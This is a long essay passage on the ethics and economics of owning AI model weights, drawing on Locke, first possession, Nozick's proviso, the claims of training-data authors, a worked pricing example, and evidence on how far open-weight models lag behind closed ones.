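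The thought experiment shows that using something can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. It does not show that copying weights is wrong, because it relies on a right over one's body that almost everyone accepts. The two sides disagree about whether a company has a comparable right over a list of numbers. Moore thinks that the labour of making something can create such a right, but that argument needs support other than the thought experiment.

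Military secrets are a better comparison for some weights. A model that is good at finding and exploiting software flaws could be dangerous in the wrong hands. But the danger would be the same if nobody owned the file, and that danger might be a reason to restrain the company as well as everyone else.

Himma (2005), in *Abundance, Rights, and Interests*, accepts that the possibility of sharing something is a reason against exclusive rights to it, but thinks this reason is far from conclusive. He thinks rights depend on how much people need a thing and what its maker has at stake, and neither can be inferred from the fact that everyone could use it at once. People plausibly have a right to information they need to survive, though they may still owe its author payment. Most people want novels and songs for pleasure, and he doubts that this outweighs an author's interest in the hours spent on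 the work. He adds that if everyone had a right to whatever can be shared, anyone could force a songwriter to hand over a song she had never performed.

On this approach, the strength of a claim to the weights depends on who wants them and why. A hospital that needs a model to diagnose patients, and that the company refuses to serve, has a much stronger claim than a rival that wants to undercut the company's prices. Even so, the hospital mainly needs the model's answers rather than its weights.

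Himma also distinguishes facts from works of imagination. If one scientist does not discover a fact, another probably will, but without Dickens nobody would have written *A Tale of Two Cities*. He uses this distinction to support the view that nobody should own genetic sequences. A model resembles both kinds of thing. Its exact weights are unique, but several companies have trained models with similar abilities within months of each other. His reasoning therefore gives a company a better claim to its weights than to the model's abilities.

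Himma's argument also suits individual authors better than companies. It rests on how much time matters to people because they will die, and he suspects that this may not justify letting an author transfer full rights to a corporation. An AI company's claim would have to come through its employees. The same reasoning could support claims by the people who wrote the training texts, who also spent hours of their lives.

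### The scarcity of models that do not exist yet

Himma also thinks that critics of intellectual property overlook the scarcity of human time. There may be infinitely many possible novels, but people can read only those that somebody has written. Mathematicians worked for centuries before anyone could read a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Adding to the supply of such works requires human time, which is as scarce in writing as in growing apples.

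Applied to AI, this means existing weights are abundant but the next model is not. Hume's argument deals only with how to share what already exists. Palmer accepts the distinction between static scarcity, where people want to use the same thing at the same time, and dynamic scarcity. He describes physical goods as scarce in both senses and ideas as not scarce in the static sense, and he thinks only static scarcity can justify property.

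Faraci answers that property rights might serve purposes other than preventing injury. The US Constitution lets Congress give authors and inventors exclusive rights for limited times in order to promote progress. If such rights lead to more inventions, that may justify them even if copying injures no one. Faraci thinks Hume's examples mislead people here, because it is hard to imagine any benefit from letting someone own the air but easy to imagine one from letting an inventor own an invention for a while.

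This reply has two weaknesses for AI companies. First, ordinary property rights and wages already cover the scarce things that go into a new model, which are mainly chips, electricity and skilled people's time. Second, somebody has to pay for these things because they are scarce, but it doesn't follow that the payer should recover the money by excluding people from the finished weights. For example, a government could pay, or a company that profits from selling chips. Whether exclusion works better is an economic question, and Kinsella argues that nobody has shown that patents and copyrights are worth their costs.

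The reply also justifies exclusive control of today's model only as far as that control helps to produce future models. It offers little reason to keep people from an old model that has already earned back its cost, or from one that the company would have built anyway. Himma similarly thinks most authors would have been willing to write books for a much shorter copyright term than the present one, which lasts for seventy years after their death.

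### A stolen copy and a found copy

Suppose a hacker breaks into a server, copies the weights of a company's closed model, and posts them on a public website. A student who has never dealt with the company or the hacker downloads the weights and runs the model on rented chips.

A hacker who copies model weights trespasses by using somebody's machine without permission. Palmer and Kinsella would condemn this as firmly as any defender of intellectual property, but the wrong would be the same whatever file the hacker copied. Strictly speaking, the person wronged is whoever owns the machine, and AI companies often rent theirs. The machine also suffers almost no damage. The company has lost exclusive control of the weights, and trespass on a server is a poor measure of that loss.

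An employee whose job involved using that server may not have trespassed by copying the same file. But the employee has broken a promise to the company, which gives the company grounds for complaint even if nobody owns the weights.

The student has neither trespassed nor broken a promise. Palmer discusses a very similar case, in which a Coca-Cola chemist prints the company's secret formula on leaflets and drops them over New York. The company could take drastic legal action against the chemist and any conspirators, but not against people who pick up the leaflets and start making the drink. Kinsella reaches the same conclusion about a reader who agrees not to copy a book and then uploads it, since strangers who download the book have agreed to nothing.

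| Who copies the weights | Trespass | Breach of contract | Breach of a right against the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker, from the server | Yes | Not unless the hacker had accepted terms | Yes |
| An employee, against the terms of the job | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| A student, from a public website | No | No | Yes |

Only a right enforceable against everyone would bind the student. Trade secret law provides some of this protection because it can bind people who know that a file was stolen. Of the two libertarians, Palmer accepts that law because he thinks it rests on promises and confidential relationships, while Kinsella includes trade secrets among the rights he wants to abolish.

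The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard tried to extend contract to people like the student. In his example, Brown shows Green a new mousetrap on condition that Green keeps it secret. Green makes a copy anyway, and Black, who has promised nothing, sees the copy and starts selling his own. Rothbard argued that nobody can pass on more rights than they have. Green never had the right to sell copies, so Black could not get it from him. Kinsella replies that this assumes somebody owns the design. If nobody does, Black needs no right from Green to use what he knows and make a mousetrap from his own materials.

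Rothbard's argument is a little more plausible for weights than for books or mousetraps. Palmer asks whether an author who can reserve the right to copy a book could also reserve the right to remember it, and Black could learn the mousetrap's design by looking at it. Nobody can memorise trillions of numbers, so a ban on copying weights would not interfere with what people know or remember. Every copy also comes from the company's own file. But this shows only where the numbers came from, and Kinsella could still say that they never belonged to anyone and that the student has only rearranged their own disk.

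Losing customers to free copies cannot give a company the right to prevent copying. The loss is real, and Herbert Spencer, a nineteenth-century English philosopher who defended copyright, pointed out that use by others may be what an author hoped to profit from. But a company suffers the same loss when a rival trains a cheaper model of its own, and nobody thinks the rival has wronged it. The loss is a wrong only if the company already had a right to keep the copier out of the market.

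Hettinger presumes in the student's favour until the company gives a good reason not to. Himma would weigh the student's interests against the company's and give little weight to mere curiosity. Moore would probably side with the company if its labour had given it a title. He thinks people may copy a wheel whose inventor used it in front of them without setting terms, but this company set terms and never showed its file to the public.

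### Three conclusions to keep apart

People who argue about owning weights often confuse three conclusions: that a company may keep its file private, that it may impose terms on the people it deals with, and that it may stop strangers from using a copy.

To justify keeping its weights private, a company needs only the right to use its servers and the freedom not to share what it knows, just as a cook may keep a recipe secret. Someone can reject all property in weights, as Kinsella does, and still accept that a company may run a closed model. Secrecy faces different objections. Himma's exception for vital information might justify forcing a company to disclose some things. Hettinger, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, considers trade secrets the most troublesome form of intellectual property because, unlike patents and copyrights, they do not require disclosure.

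A company can bind people by contract only if they consent and it offers them something in return. Moore argues that the company must already be entitled to what it offers. Moore credits the law professor Justin Hughes with the example of a gangster who makes people accept terms for using stolen works, which does not bind them to anything. The developer of a closed model can meet this condition without owning the weights, because it sells answers from chips that it owns or rents. A company that has published its weights has less to offer people who already have a copy. Kinsella adds a practical problem with contracts that forbid copying. If the penalty is small, buyers will treat it as a fee, and if it is huge, few will sign and the rest will look for a pirated copy.

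To stop strangers from using a copy of its model weights, a company needs a reason that applies even to people who have promised it nothing and have not touched its machines. Its right to lock its own servers does not provide one, and neither do the terms its customers accepted. The fact that everyone could use the weights at once does not rule out such a reason.

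## First use and labour as grounds for control

Philosophers and lawyers have long given two reasons why a property right should bind even strangers. Some say a thing belongs to whoever had it first, and others say it belongs to whoever worked on it. People who say "we built it, so it's ours" tend to mean both, but a person can meet one condition without the other. Someone who finds a gold nugget by chance is the first to hold it but has done no work, while a miner may dig all day for ore that belongs to an employer.

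### A dead fox in New York

American law students usually learn about first possession from *Pierson v Post* (1805). Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across unowned land in New York, and had almost caught it, when Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it away. Post sued and won before a justice in Queens county, but New York's Supreme Court of Judicature reversed the decision.

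Everyone agreed that a wild fox has no owner until somebody takes possession of it, so the judges only had to decide what counts as possession. Justice Tompkins, writing for the majority, held that pursuit is not enough. A hunter has to bring the animal under "certain control" by catching or killing it, mortally wounding it and continuing the chase, or trapping it so that it can't escape. Otherwise, he reasoned, anyone who had seen or flushed out a fox could sue whoever killed it, which would cause many quarrels.

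Justice Livingston dissented in *Pierson*, where the majority had rewarded control. He would have given the fox to a pursuer with a reasonable prospect of catching it. Foxes raided farmyards, so he thought the law should encourage people to kill them, and he argued that nobody would keep hounds and ride for hours in the cold if a "saucy intruder" could carry off the fox at dusk. The English philosopher John Locke had taken much the same view more than a century earlier. In *Chapter 5. Of Property*, from his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he observed that people regard a hunted hare as belonging to whoever is chasing it, because finding and pursuing it already takes labour.

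### Why the first should win

It is not obvious why arriving first should give anyone a right against everyone who comes later. The legal scholar Richard Epstein defended this rule of first possession in *Possession as the Root of Title* (1979). According to Abraham Bell's *Title in the shadow of possession*, Epstein's main reasons were that people had long used the rule and that it put things into private hands quickly. Epstein's *Past and Future* (1986) gives a longer practical defence. The rule lets people acquire things without waiting for a king or legislature to grant them, and it gives each thing one owner. Time also makes it easy to rank any number of claimants, whereas asking judges to weigh how substantially each had used a field would lead to many lawsuits.

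In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, Haddock doubted that the ease of identifying an owner under first possession proves much, because any rule with a single measure picks out one owner, even a rule that gives each field to the tallest claimant. Rewarding speed also makes people rush to claim things before they have a use for them. Epstein conceded this but thought the alternatives were worse.

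Rose (1994) offers a different defence in *Property and Persuasion*, which reprints her 1985 essay on possession. She treats taking possession as a way of telling other people "this is mine", as when Chicagoans put a chair in a parking space they have shovelled clear of snow. Clear signs let others know whom to ask and whom to pay, so they can bargain instead of fighting. By the same reasoning, an owner who lets a trespasser openly farm a plot for twenty years or so can lose it, because by then everyone else may have taken the farmer for the owner.

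Signs of possession work only if the people who see them understand them, and courts decide whose understanding counts. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), one side argued that Native Americans had never done enough on their land to own it. The Supreme Court decided the case on other grounds, but Rose doubts that any nomadic people could have met the common law's test, which depends on signs that farmers and traders would recognise.

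### What it would mean to capture a model

Epstein and Rose discuss things that several people might want to claim, such as a fox or a field. Model weights don't exist until a company trains the model, and when training stops the company has the only copy. If starting a training run is like pursuing the fox, then storing the finished file is the capture, and it gives the company control certain enough to satisfy the New York court in Pierson v. Post. The company is the first possessor of its weights because it made them.

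Possession of model weights gives others little notice of the claim, and notice was Rose's reason for respecting possession. A company may announce that a model exists, but it hides the numbers, so no outsider can see exactly what it claims. Rose observes that ideas are hard to mark clearly, which is why patent and copyright systems use documents and registers instead of fences. Epstein similarly sees the patent office as a register of who came first for things that nobody can physically hold. Weights have no such register, but the lack of notice does little harm as long as the claim covers only those exact numbers, because nobody will arrive at them by accident.

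First possession also gives a company no claim against a second lab that trains its own model. The rule settles who gets a thing when two people want the same one, and the second lab has made a separate model. The first lab could object only if it had taken possession of an ability, such as finding flaws in software, and not just a file. But no act marks where an ability begins and ends as clearly as killing a fox establishes who possesses it. Letting companies own abilities would also give each new one to whichever company reached it first, even by a few weeks. First possession matters more for chips and electricity, where companies queue for the same supply.

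The student who downloads a leaked copy is a harder case, because the student and the company each possess their own file and neither has the other's. If the thing to possess is instead the pattern that all the copies share, the company lost control of it when the copies spread. The law of wild animals doesn't help the company, since a captured fox that escapes to the woods is free for the next hunter. Rose recalls the distinction in *Moby-Dick* between a "fast-fish", which somebody has marked as owned, and a "loose-fish", which anyone may take. The company will prefer to compare its model to a stray sheep, which still belongs to the farmer. But a natural reason for treating sheep differently from foxes is that the farmer has bred and fed them, which is an argument from labour.

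### Locke's argument from labour

Locke wanted to explain how anyone could come to own part of a world that God had given to everybody, without first asking everybody's permission. He wrote that if people had needed that permission to pick up acorns, they would have starved despite the plenty around them.

1. The earth, and whatever it produces by itself, belongs to all people in common.
2. Each person owns their own person, and therefore their own labour.
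3. Someone who takes a thing out of the state that nature left it in mixes their labour with it.
4. Nobody else has a right to a thing that contains that person's labour.
5. So the thing becomes the labourer's property, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left in common for others.

Locke added that people may take only as much as they can use before it spoils.

The second premise, that people own their labour, is open to question. Rose asks why we should accept it when the argument is supposed to explain how people come to own anything. Epstein's 1979 article, which Hughes quotes in *The Philosophy of Intellectual Property* (1988), goes further and argues that if people own their bodies simply because they possess them, then possessing an unclaimed object should also be enough to own it, and labour adds nothing. The company's claim would then rest on first possession, which protects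 its file and little else. Defenders of Locke can reply that labour does matter, because people deserve something for their trouble. Most people who think an AI company should own its model probably have this in mind.

*A Property Right in Self-Expression* (Gordon, 1993) notes that the US Supreme Court cited Locke in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), when it held that the intangible products of someone's labour and invention can be property under the Takings Clause. That clause requires the government to pay for property it takes. The case concerned trade secrets in pesticide data, which makes it a fairly close precedent for model weights. But Monsanto's property right came from Missouri's trade secret law, so the Court did not have to rely on Locke to establish it.

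### A training run as labour

Chips do nearly all the arithmetic in a training run, and employees do most of the remaining work. Under Locke's account, the company can still own the result, because he counted "the grass my horse has bit" and "the turfs my servant has cut" as his own. On this point his account is more favourable to AI companies than copyright law, which requires a human author. The company's workers also do much more than gather material. They write the training code and clean and label the data, and they or contractors grade the model's answers so that it learns which ones to give.

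The first premise is the problem, because acorns grow by themselves, but other people wrote the training texts, and many of them are alive and hold copyright. Locke condemned taking what somebody else had already improved. Whoever meddled with it, he wrote, "desired the benefit of another's pains, which he had no right to". An AI company could cite this passage against anyone who distils its model, but a novelist whose work was used in training could also cite it against the company.

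The company's best answer is that it drew on grammar, facts, common ways of arguing and the published methods of machine learning, rather than on the texts themselves. These belong to nobody, and the company worked hard to get them into a usable form. This describes much of what a model learns, though not the novels that some models can reproduce. It also limits what the company can claim, because other labs remain free to draw on the same grammar and facts.

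### How much the labour earns

Even if labour earns something, it may not earn the whole result. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined pouring a can of his own tomato juice into the sea, where it spreads evenly through the water. He asked whether he would then own the sea or would have wasted his juice. People who mix something they own with something they don't may just lose what they owned.

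In the same 1989 article that set out the presumption in favour of sharing, Hettinger objected that labour entitles people at most to the value they added to a product. He argued that when several people lift a car, the last person needed to get it off the ground should not receive full credit for lifting it. Similarly, an inventor who makes a small change to what earlier generations worked out should not receive full credit for the result.

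Locke estimated that labour accounts for nine-tenths of the value of the useful products of the earth, or more likely ninety-nine hundredths, so a farmer who encloses a field takes almost nothing of value from the common stock. The same reasoning works against an AI company, because the material used to train its model was itself produced by other people's labour. Locke credited a loaf of bread to the ploughman, reaper and baker, and also to the people who broke the oxen, dug the iron and felled the timber for the plough, before he gave up listing them. A similar list for a language model would include everyone who wrote text used to train it.

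Added value is a workable measure of a contribution when a farmer plants an empty field, but it breaks down when two contributions are useless without each other, as a company's work and its training texts are. Suppose the finished model is worth 100. Without the company's work, there would be only texts and no model. Without the texts, the same engineers and chips would be training on random characters, and the model would be worth nothing. By this measure, each side adds 100, so together they can claim 200 out of a total of 100. People in that position normally settle their shares by bargaining, but most writers never had the chance.

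Mossoff (2012), in *Saving Locke from Marx*, argues that this line of criticism misreads Locke. He says Hettinger and Nozick took Locke to mean physical labour that creates economic value in proportion to the effort. On Mossoff's reading, Locke meant productive work of the mind as well as the body, and by value he meant what helps people to live and flourish. If that is right, the sum above is irrelevant, and whoever makes a useful thing may own all of it. But we would still have to decide who made the model, and Mossoff's reading gives full credit to mental work, which is what the writers contributed.

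Users can also make a claim based on labour. Frazier (2026), in *Locke, Meet Claude*, argues that people who adapt an AI tool to their own values and work are mixing their labour with it, and that governments should therefore be slower to interfere with its use. This gives governments some reason for restraint. But a user's claim to the model itself seems much like claiming to own the sea after pouring tomato juice into it, to use Nozick's example, because one person's instructions and files don't change the underlying weights.

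### The people who wrote the training texts

If labour gives a title to whatever it goes into, as the company holds, writers can make a good case that their title to the model is as good as the company's. Their labour went into the model because training consisted largely of adjusting the weights until the model could predict their sentences. The company can claim the labour of its engineers, who sold it for wages much as Locke's servant did, but most of the writers sold the company nothing. The same argument applies to the programmers whose public code a model learned from and the people who answered questions on forums.

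Some people whose work became training data had agreed to terms about who owned it. *Collective ownership of AI* (Furendal 2024) gives the example of Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers have answered each other's questions since 2008. When the company sold AI developers access to the forum's archive and users complained, it pointed to its terms, which made their answers its property. Furendal doubts that this settles the matter, because many users agreed to those terms before they or the company had heard of training data.

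Furendal's account also shows how unequal the contributors are. Greg Rutkowski, a digital artist, had posted many fantasy pictures with careful descriptions, which made them unusually good training material, and in 2022 users noticed that image generators often imitated his style. Furendal thinks a licensing scheme could settle what people like Rutkowski are owed. Nearly everyone else's individual data is almost worthless, and companies that help people sell their data typically earn them between $5 and $15 a month.

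Removing one blog post from the training data would make no noticeable difference to a model, though without everyone's writing there would be no model. This weakens the claim that each writer has an equal title. Locke's argument concerns the individual who picked the acorns, and it does not easily support a title that millions of people hold only as a group. Furendal responds by treating the data as a commons that everyone has inherited, including from earlier generations. He thinks companies that enclose it owe compensation, though not necessarily a share of ownership.

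The standard reply to the writers is that they have lost nothing, since they can still use and sell their works, and other labs can learn from the same copies. To illustrate the sceptic's view, Furendal describes a company that builds a power plant on a stream. The company owns the electricity and leaves the water flowing for anyone who wants to build another plant. Locke likewise argues that someone who takes a long drink from a river and leaves the whole river to others "does as good as take nothing at all".

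The reply that the novelist still has the novel is a good one, but it also works against AI companies. A student who copies leaked weights leaves the company with every number it had, so if the reply defeats the novelist's complaint, it also defeats the company's. The company could answer that it learned from the novel while the student copied the whole file. I think labour can support at most a complaint against copying the weights, not one against learning from the model's outputs. The company would then have to drop its complaint about distillation or find another basis for it.

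Furendal replies to the comparison with the stream that developers collected the web when it was full of human writing and cost almost nothing to gather, and that nobody will get it so cheaply again. He also expected that models trained on other models' output would degrade, but this looks less of a threat now that developers routinely use synthetic data. His other worry is more convincing today. News organisations pay people to write the articles that make good training material. Training leaves existing articles available to others, but if AI drains those organisations' income, there may be fewer new ones for anyone.

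### Enough, and as good

Whether that matters depends on the Lockean proviso, Locke's condition that there be "enough, and as good" left for others. Locke thought it was easy to meet when land was plentiful. In England, however, where villagers held a common by agreement, nobody could enclose part of it without the others' consent, because the remainder would not be as good for them as the whole had been. A forum that its users built under shared rules resembles an English common more than a wilderness. But scraping the forum doesn't close any of it to its users, so scraping would breach the proviso only if it caused some other loss.

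Locke held that if someone let the crops on their enclosed land spoil, others could take over the land. Weights do not rot, but newer models soon surpass them. By analogy, a company that retires a model and neither runs nor sells it has a weak claim to keep withholding the weights, unless releasing them would be dangerous. Frazier suggests extending this rule against spoilage to hoarded data and perhaps to computing power, but admits that companies will probably use all the computing power they have.

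William Fisher's *Theories of Intellectual Property* explains that Nozick read the proviso as allowing people to acquire property through labour as long as others suffer no net harm, compared with a world in which nobody could acquire things that way. Losing the chance to claim something first does not count as harm. An inventor's patent passes this test, because without the inventor there would have been no invention for others to use. But Nozick held that anyone who invents the same thing independently must remain free to use it, and that the patent should last only about as long as others would have needed to invent it themselves.

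Weights pass this test easily, because nobody had them before the company made them and rivals remain free to train their own. But if the company claimed a right over what its model can do, Nozick's time limit would end that right within months, given how quickly rivals catch up. A right over the exact weights could last much longer, since nobody else would ever have produced them.

Gordon starts from the same text but reaches a stricter condition, because she thinks any theory of natural rights must protect the public as well as those whose labour creates the work. Once a work has changed the world, people may come to depend on it, and shutting them out can then leave them worse off than if it had never appeared. *A Natural Right to Copy* (Lunney, 2019) describes this as turning the natural-rights case for copyright on its head. Gordon accepts that labour can give authors a right, but uses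 Locke's own proviso to show that the right need be neither perpetual nor unduly broad.

### The displaced translator

A freelance translator may lose clients to a model trained partly on her published translations. Although she is worse off than if the model had never existed, Nozick's proviso does not count this kind of loss. In his example, someone takes unowned materials, makes what another person sells and competes with them, and the seller's loss does not violate the proviso. The translator can object that the materials in Nozick's example belonged to nobody, whereas the training texts were partly hers. That objection concerns how the company obtained its training data, and paying her for the use of her work would largely meet it.

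Her loss gives her only a weak case against exclusive control of the weights. Her clients left because the model can translate, not because the company kept the weights secret. If the company had published them, her clients could have had their translations even more cheaply and would still have left.

Gordon's concern applies later. Suppose the translator adapts and starts using the model for her first drafts, and her clients get used to receiving work the next day at half the old price. Then the company closes her account or triples what it charges her. She can't return to her old rates and deadlines, because clients no longer accept them. Either change therefore leaves her worse off than if the model had never existed, rather than back where she started, as is usually assumed. On Gordon's reading, this breaches the proviso.

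Nozick could perhaps accept that without changing his test, if he measured the harm at the moment of refusal and treated it as the result of the company's exclusion rather than of competition. On either view, the translator could claim continued access on reasonable terms, but not a share of the company or a copy of the weights. The strength of her claim depends on her alternatives. She has hardly any claim against the company if she can switch to another company's model in an afternoon or rent an open-weight one from any of several hosts, and a much stronger one if her whole profession relies on a model that only one company can supply.

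## Investment as a ground: paying for what others could copy

An AI company could argue for exclusive control without claiming that it deserves its model. Training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and investors may refuse to spend that much on a file that everyone else could copy for nothing. On this view exclusion is a way of getting models made, so the argument applies only to money that investors have not yet spent. A company that says "we paid for it, so it's ours" is instead making a version of the argument from labour, treating its spending as a form of effort.

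If Congress created a property right in weights, companies whose models are already finished would receive a windfall. Economists object to the same kind of windfall when legislatures lengthen the copyright in books whose authors are dead. Taking existing protection away is riskier. If a government seized the weights of every current model, the models would still exist, but potential investors in the next one would expect to lose it too. The incentive argument can therefore support keeping rules that investors relied on, even for models that have already earned back their cost.

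### Arrow and Plant

The economist Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, gave the argument its standard form. Information is expensive to produce and almost free to pass on. Once it exists, people get the most out of it if everyone can have it for the cost of sending it. But a producer who sold at that price would earn nothing, and one who restricts the information enough to profit keeps it from people who could have used it at almost no cost. Arrow expected competing firms to invest too little in research, and thought that governments or other bodies that do not depend on profit should pay for much of it. He did not conclude that inventors needed stronger property rights.

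Arrow also noticed that information is hard to sell, because buyers cannot tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay. AI companies have largely avoided this problem because customers can try a closed model without receiving its weights.

A generation earlier, the British economist Plant (1934) was more sceptical. In *The Economic Theory Concerning Patents for Inventions*, he observed that patents create scarcity and complained that their defenders never asked what inventors would otherwise be doing. If the prospect of a monopoly draws people into inventing, it draws them away from other work, and the value of that work must be subtracted from the value of the inventions. The engineers and chips used to train another nearly identical frontier model could instead have trained weather models or served existing customers, so more spending on training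 is a gain only if it is worth more than those alternatives.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $40 million to train a model. Running it costs $2 a year per subscriber. At a price of $10 a year nobody subscribes, and each dollar off the price adds a million subscribers, so the price in dollars is 10 minus the number of subscribers in millions.

A sole seller would charge $6, sell 4 million subscriptions and make $4 on each, earning $16 million a year. At $5 or $7 it would earn only $15 million. The subscribers gain too, because many would have paid more. Their gains range from nothing to $4 and average $2, or $8 million a year in all. Another 4 million people value the model at between $2 and $6, more than it costs to serve them, but go without. They miss out on value that also comes to $8 million a year, which nobody receives.

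Now suppose that anyone may copy the weights. Rival hosts undercut each other until the price reaches $2. All 8 million people who value the model above its running cost subscribe, and they gain $32 million a year in total. The company that trained the model earns nothing above its running costs and never recovers its $40 million. If it foresees this, it will not train the model, and the buyers will gain nothing.

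With sole control, the company recovers its $40 million in two and a half years, ignoring interest. Each year of exclusion after that moves $16 million from buyers to the company and destroys $8 million of value. Economists call that $16 million rent, meaning income beyond what was needed to get the model built.

Recovery takes two and a half years only in the most favourable case. At 10 per cent interest, it takes about three years. If half of such projects fail, the successful ones must also cover the failures, which takes five years even without interest. If customers abandon the model after two years, it brings in only $32 million, so nobody will train it, even though buyers could have gained $64 million from it at a price of $2.

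Real companies recover their investment sooner than this seller because they charge customers different prices. A company that could charge each customer the most they would pay would earn $32 million a year and recover its investment in 15 months. No value would be lost, but the buyers would gain nothing.

If running the model costs *c* dollars per subscriber, the sole seller earns (10 − *c*)²/4 million dollars a year and needs 160/(10 − *c*)² years to recover the training cost.

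| Running cost | Sole seller's price | Seller earns a year | Value lost a year | Buyers' yearly gain if copying is free | Years to recover $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $5 | $25m | $12.5m | $50m | 1.6 |
| $2 | $6 | $16m | $8m | $32m | 2.5 |
| $4 | $7 | $9m | $4.5m | $18m | 4.4 |

Supplying another copy of a song or an e-book uses almost no resources, whereas every answer from a frontier model takes up chip time. Excluding people from a frontier model therefore does less damage, but the exclusion also needs to last longer to recover the investment.

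The developer is protected when copiers have higher running costs than it does. Suppose a rival may copy the weights freely but rents its chips on worse terms, so it pays $4 a year per subscriber while the developer pays $2. The developer can charge just under $4, keep all 6 million customers at that price and earn almost $12 million a year. It recovers the training cost in about three years and four months without any right to stop people copying.

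### A head start or a prize

A head start can also replace a legal right. Suppose the developer has the market to itself for some months before rivals offer something equally good and the price falls to $2. It would earn $5.3 million in four months or $10.7 million in eight, both far below the $40 million cost of training. But a given model needs less exclusion in a bigger market, because training costs the same however many customers the model has. If every dollar off the price attracted 7.5 million people instead of one million, the developer would earn $120 million a year and recover the training cost in four months.

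However, developers spend more on training the next model to win a larger market, so their training costs rise along with sales. A longer period of exclusion might then lead the same companies to spend more competing with each other, which is a version of Plant's worry.

A government could instead pay the $40 million itself, as a prize, and publish the weights. The price would be $2 from the first day. Over two and a half years, buyers would gain $80 million, or $40 million if they also paid the tax that funded the prize, compared with $20 million under a sole seller. The extra $20 million is value that would have been lost at the sole seller's higher price. But in practice some of the tax would fall on people who never use the model, and taxes discourage some useful work. Officials would also need to know that the model costs $40 million and is worth having, and a wrong guess would lose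 public money rather than a private investor's.

### What already keeps rivals out

Rivals in the example could copy the weights as soon as the model was finished. Nobody can do that with a closed frontier model, because the company keeps the weights secret and trade secret law protects that secrecy.

Scarce chips would limit copying even if the weights were public. If hosts had only enough chips to serve 5 million subscribers in total, the price could not fall below $5, however many companies had the weights. A developer that served 2 million of those subscribers would earn $6 million a year, and the other hosts would earn $9 million between them. Scarcity therefore helps a developer with large data centres much more than one without. When Moonshot AI published K3's weights, most of the hosting companies that Willison found on the first day charged the same price as Moonshot AI, so free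 copying did not immediately drive the price down to the running cost. Possible explanations are limited chips and the separate agreement that the licence requires of larger hosts.

Investors have put large sums into frontier models without a property right in weights. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure alone cost almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026. The company's revenue had passed $65 billion a year by August, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). These figures make it hard to believe that weights need a new exclusive right to attract investment.

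They do not show that companies would invest as much with no exclusion at all. Everyone who invested in Anthropic knew that it could lock its servers, hold its staff to confidentiality and sue a thief. If a law made every developer publish its weights on release, some of that money would probably go elsewhere. Moonshot AI publishes its weights and keeps training new models, but it started behind the frontier, where training is cheaper because others have already shown what works. The White House also accuses it of distilling an American model. Moonshot's case shows that some investment continues when weights are published, but not whether investment at the frontier would.

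### How quickly open-weight rivals catch up

The developers' best evidence that they need more protection is the speed at which others match them. Researchers usually measure this as a lag, the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the first closed model that scored as high. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag at around three months. For early 2026, it found an average of four months and a difference in score about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

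Other tests give longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from China. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On a set of benchmarks that CAISI fixed in advance, some of them not public, the lag was about eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that draws on 17 benchmarks, also reports shorter lags on public tests (four to six months) than on private ones (eight to ten). The longer figures are probably a better guide for a buyer with unfamiliar work to do, because developers can tune a model to a public test and its questions can leak into the training data.

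In cybersecurity, the gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed over the year to mid-2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That comparison left out K3, whose weights Moonshot AI had not yet released. K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40 per cent less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the newest closed models at cyber tasks.

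In the worked example, a lead of four to eight months would be far too short. Frontier companies survive on such leads partly because their markets are huge and partly because they keep releasing better models, so a customer who wants the best one has to keep paying. Closed models also sell at a premium after rivals match them. AISI calculated from advertised prices that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Customers may be paying for reliability or convenience, or may simply not have switched yet.

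American developers seem to feel the pressure. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argued in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that their chief executives would have little reason to lobby against open-weight models unless they saw a serious threat. Some of the pressure comes from the developers' own cheaper models. CAISI found that OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini had about the same overall ability as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and more expensive on the other two.

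A property right in weights would do almost nothing to stop rivals from catching up, because they trained their own models. If the lead is too short to pay for frontier training, the law would have to restrict distillation, and that would help only if distillation is what makes the lead short, which nobody has shown. To the extent that rivals catch up through their own research, a ban on distillation would protect American companies from ordinary competition, which the incentive argument does not justify.

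### News, phone books and filters

American law has protected an investment from free riders before. During the First World War, the British and French governments barred William Randolph Hearst's International News Service from sending dispatches over their cables. The agency copied Associated Press stories from public bulletin boards and early editions in the eastern states. It then wired them west, where its newspapers could print them as soon as AP's own members did. In *International News Service v. Associated Press* (1918), the US Supreme Court ruled for AP. The majority held that nobody could own the news itself, but it recognised a "quasi property" in news between competitors, because AP could not afford to gather news if rivals could take it for nothing and sell it at the same moment.

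In effect, the Court protected only AP's head start. Readers remained free to repeat the news to anyone they liked, and INS had to wait only until the stories had lost their commercial value as news. Justice Brandeis dissented, arguing that the cost of producing knowledge was not enough to make it property and that once its producer has communicated it to others, it is "free as the air to common use". He thought the legislature should design any remedy for free riding.

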